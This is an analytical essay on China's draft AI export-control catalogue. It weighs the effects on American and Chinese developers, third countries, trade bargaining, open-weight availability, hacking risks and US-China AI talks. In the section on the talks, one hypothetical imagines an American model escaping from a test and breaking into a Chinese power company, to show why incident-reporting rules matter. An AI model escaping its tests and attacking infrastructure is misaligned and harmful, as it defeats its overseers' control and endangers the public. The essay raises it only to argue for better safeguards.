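Cui Fan, the trade scholar who said the catalogue could stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology, also told Global Times that certain countries restrict Chinese research while forcing China to transfer its technology. Rong Zhihui, writing in 南风窗, calls the new policy one of "technological sovereignty". Rong says the regulation on outbound investment controls what companies do with their staff and shares, while the catalogue defines the country's core assets. In this account, the state has to draw these lines before its AI companies expand abroad on a large scale, so that the companies can compete freely within them.

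Withholding Chinese AI from American developers shifts the balance only if they were using it or soon would have been. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have little reason to build on Chinese weights, because their own models are better. American companies that publish open models depend much more on Chinese weights, since most of the large open models they released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Losing access to new Chinese weights would therefore hurt the American companies that are furthest from the frontier.

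A leading laboratory can use a good method developed by a weaker one. Suppose an American company has a million AI chips and a Chinese company has 100,000. The Chinese company finds a way to get 10% more work out of each chip. If it keeps the method secret, its chips do the work of 110,000, and the gap narrows from 10:1 to about 9:1. If it publishes the method and the American company adopts it, the American company gains the equivalent of 100,000 chips, as many as the Chinese company owns, and the gap returns to 10:1.

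This is a good argument for secrecy, but the draft catalogue would create little secrecy, since it barely restricts open publication. The argument supports much stricter rules than MOFCOM has proposed. The limits on companies and staff probably protect more know-how than the catalogue would, because engineers can explain what their papers leave out.

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that American controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Chinese controls on training methods would probably cause a shorter delay, even if the methods stayed secret, because a rival laboratory can rediscover a method much more easily than China can build an advanced lithography machine.

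### The cost to Chinese developers

According to Luong, the leading American laboratories have bet on models that need enormous amounts of compute, while China has organised its AI industry around open development and rapid use. Luong wrote in March 2026, seven months before the draft catalogue, but the argument suggests that making Chinese models harder to get abroad would damage what China does best. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* reports this concern, which arose while developers worldwide were turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones.

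Chinese developers hope that companies building on their open models will buy cloud and support services, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. A control that left the models with fewer foreign users would therefore reduce later sales, as well as the free improvements that outsiders make to the models.

The harm depends on whether the controls keep foreigners from using Chinese models. The draft mainly affects companies that want to install an unpublished model in a customer's data centre. On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed about 37% more tokens a week in mid-November than just before the draft appeared. Those figures cover API use, which the draft does not restrict, so they could miss a loss of private contracts.

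Developers could also lose customers even if MOFCOM never refused a licence. In the summer of 2026, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised readers to stop assuming that every future release would be available, though it did not expect Chinese open models to disappear. A German software company that took this advice might choose a slightly weaker model whose next version it was sure to get. Companies rarely announce such decisions, so these losses would be hard to see.

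On present evidence, the controls have done Chinese model developers little harm abroad. They have hurt founders and investors more, because selling a company to an American buyer has become much harder.

### Countries that depend on both powers

The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 created new uncertainty about closed American models, according to *Open or Closed* from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Chinese officials were soon discussing limits of their own. A company in a country without a frontier developer, such as Brazil or Indonesia, now has to consider that either the American or the Chinese government could cut it off from its supplier.

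Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that free Chinese models create a dependence of their own. Sharma summarizes China's strategy as "give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency". The stack is what a customer needs to use the weights, such as cloud computing and technical support. A country that had bought the whole stack would have more to lose from Chinese controls than the United States, which has its own models, chips and cloud companies, though Sharma does not rank the losers.

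Having two possible suppliers also protects a country, unless both cut it off at once. In June, when the American models became unavailable, Moonshot and Z.ai were releasing strong open ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the United States restricts its best models and a 10% chance that China does. If the two decisions are unrelated, the chance of both in the same year is 1%. But a war over Taiwan could lead both governments to impose restrictions in the same week, so the chance of losing both suppliers could be much closer to 10% than to 1%.

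If access breaks down, third countries would still have the weights they had already downloaded, but many would have trouble running them. Their ability to run them is more exposed to US controls than to Chinese ones, because the American rule of November also requires licences for advanced chips bound for countries such as Indonesia and Brazil. Third countries may well lose more than either large power, but Chinese export controls would be only one of the causes, and so far a minor one.

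### Something to bargain with

Rong also argues that the catalogue, as a legal list of controlled technologies, gives China a bargaining chip and a bottom line in international negotiations on AI governance, on equal terms with other powers. Rong presents this as one of several purposes. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted by China Money Network, said the catalogue showed how fragile the trade truce with the United States was and warned that Washington might retaliate.

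A threat to withhold something works only if the other side wants it. The United States wants China's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China's controls on them, imposed in response to American tariffs, cut supplies to the United States and other countries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the American side was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels" at the September 2026 summit in Washington. An American carmaker has to stop production if it runs out of magnets, but an American software company that cannot get the next Chinese model can use an American one.

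The draft also exempts most of the Chinese AI that Americans use, such as published weights and API access. A government that wanted the most leverage would have threatened to restrict those first. The timing is inconclusive because the comment period ended four days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, but MOFCOM had been consulting companies since June.

Some exchange of concessions is still possible, because the two governments discuss AI and tariffs together. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that their economic negotiators also discussed AI in September. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At present the bargaining view fits the rare-earth controls well but the AI entries poorly. It would look much better if, around the time the truce ends,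 MOFCOM softened the final catalogue and Washington relaxed its chip rules.

### If every new Chinese release disappeared

A complete stop to Chinese open releases is unlikely under the draft, but imagining one helps measure their value. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Without new Chinese open models, people who rely on downloads would soon be about three months further behind.

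Users would lose nothing on the first day, because they could keep using K3.1 Pro. The loss would grow until American open models overtook K3.1 Pro. The table shows how far users would fall behind where they would have been, assuming that Chinese models would otherwise have stayed three months behind the frontier. In the last column, the lag of American open models behind the frontier shrinks steadily from six months to four over the year.

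| Months after the last Chinese release | American open models stay six months behind | They progress at half the frontier's speed | They close to four months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| 3 | 3 months | 3 months | 2½ months |
| 6 | 3 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 12 | 3 months | 9 months | 1 month |

The middle column is plausible because American developers build many of their open models on Chinese ones. Without access to new Chinese models, they would have to keep using an ageing one or train their own base model, which takes far more compute than adapting an existing one. American companies that publish weights partly to compete with Qwen and Kimi would also have less reason to publish their best models.

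The scenario in the last column is also plausible. Users who could no longer get new Chinese models would move to Amazon, Nvidia or Mistral, and outside developers would start improving those companies' models instead. Chinese methods that are already public would help the three companies catch up. The American government might also subsidise open models if it saw a chance to replace China as the world's supplier.

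Prices would probably rise more slowly than quality fell. Any cloud company could still offer K3.1 Pro, so nobody could charge much more for a worse model. But K3.1 Pro would gradually stop being good enough for new kinds of work, and sellers of better models would face less competition. Z.ai charged less than a tenth as much per output token for GLM-5.2 as Anthropic did for Fable 5. If Chinese companies still sold their new models through APIs, as the draft allows, their low prices would continue to put pressure on those sellers. A hospital that cannot send its records to China would not benefit, however.

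Users would immediately have less choice. In August 2026, four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese, according to BOFIT. A developer in Seoul who builds on Qwen might find an American model with a similar score that handles Korean less well, comes in the wrong size or has a more restrictive licence. A loss of three months on a general index could therefore set some users back by much more than that.

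### Dangerous capabilities

MOFCOM justifies its AI controls mainly by the danger of misuse. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the chip controls failed, but even they accept that export controls could be justified for a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, because a hostile actor could use it to attack fragile financial systems.

The draft would probably slow the spread of AI hacking abilities only slightly. It covers specialised hacking tools, but a criminal group with good programmers can instead adapt a general model such as GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, as EconoTimes notes. The controls would therefore mostly stop groups that lack the skill to adapt one.

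Stopping all new Chinese releases would do more. If American open models trail Chinese ones by about three months at hacking, as they do on a general index, attackers who need their own copy of a model would wait about that much longer for each new ability. A bank with access to a closed model that already had the ability could use that time to find and fix flaws in its systems. A small company without such access would gain much less, and might lose the open model it uses for defence. The delay would shrink if American developers published stronger open models to replace the Chinese ones.

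### Racing

Restricting access can lead a rival to build its own version. According to AsiaOne, the abilities of models like Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to develop similar ones. But the companies might have done so even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the American chip controls of October 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT that November as two shocks that hit Chinese developers almost at the same time. Similarly, nobody can say how much of the effort that followed came from being denied chips and how much from seeing what a rival had built.

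Chinese export controls give American laboratories little new reason to hurry, since they do not depend on Chinese models, but secrecy about those models could. As long as Moonshot publishes its weights, American and British government testers can measure how far behind it is. If China kept its best models at home, American officials would have to guess, and a government that fears losing a race is likely to assume that its rival is close. Closed American models have the same effect on Chinese officials.

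China's refusal of American chips could also work in the other direction, by making an American pause easier to defend. Anthropic has called for limits on the speed of frontier development but, as Rhodium Group explains, it argues that the United States can slow down only if China does too. By limiting H200 imports, Beijing is slowing its own developers for now. Chinese officials did not choose the policy to make a pause easier, and they expect it to speed up China's development in the long run.

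### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed in Washington in September to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two countries have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, according to AsiaOne. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to include ways of testing advanced models before release, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

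These are modest steps. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing before release. China calls the talks an AI dialogue, while the White House prefers the term "super intelligence".

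The vagueness could be dangerous. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. If Washington reports it within an hour, Beijing could treat it as an accident. If American officials decide that it falls below their threshold for reporting, China may discover the intrusion on its own and take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche makes a similar argument about technical events that a government could misread, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes.

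A more ambitious agreement would limit how fast both countries develop frontier models. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. That is a reason for Washington to keep its chip controls as leverage. But the threat might not work, because Beijing wants to become self-reliant and is already turning away many of the chips the United States was willing to sell.

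China's catalogue could make it easier for China and the United States to agree to keep the weights of very dangerous models private. Each government would need a legal way to stop its own companies from publishing them. The licence for first releases would give MOFCOM that power once the catalogue is final. The United States' legal powers over models are uncertain, as its attempt to control Fable 5 in June showed.

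Both sides would also have to agree on which models were too dangerous. The draft's size and compute thresholds would not settle that, because a smaller model can be very good at hacking. MOFCOM could refuse a licence over a bad test result, but no Chinese rule in force appears to require a developer to run the test.
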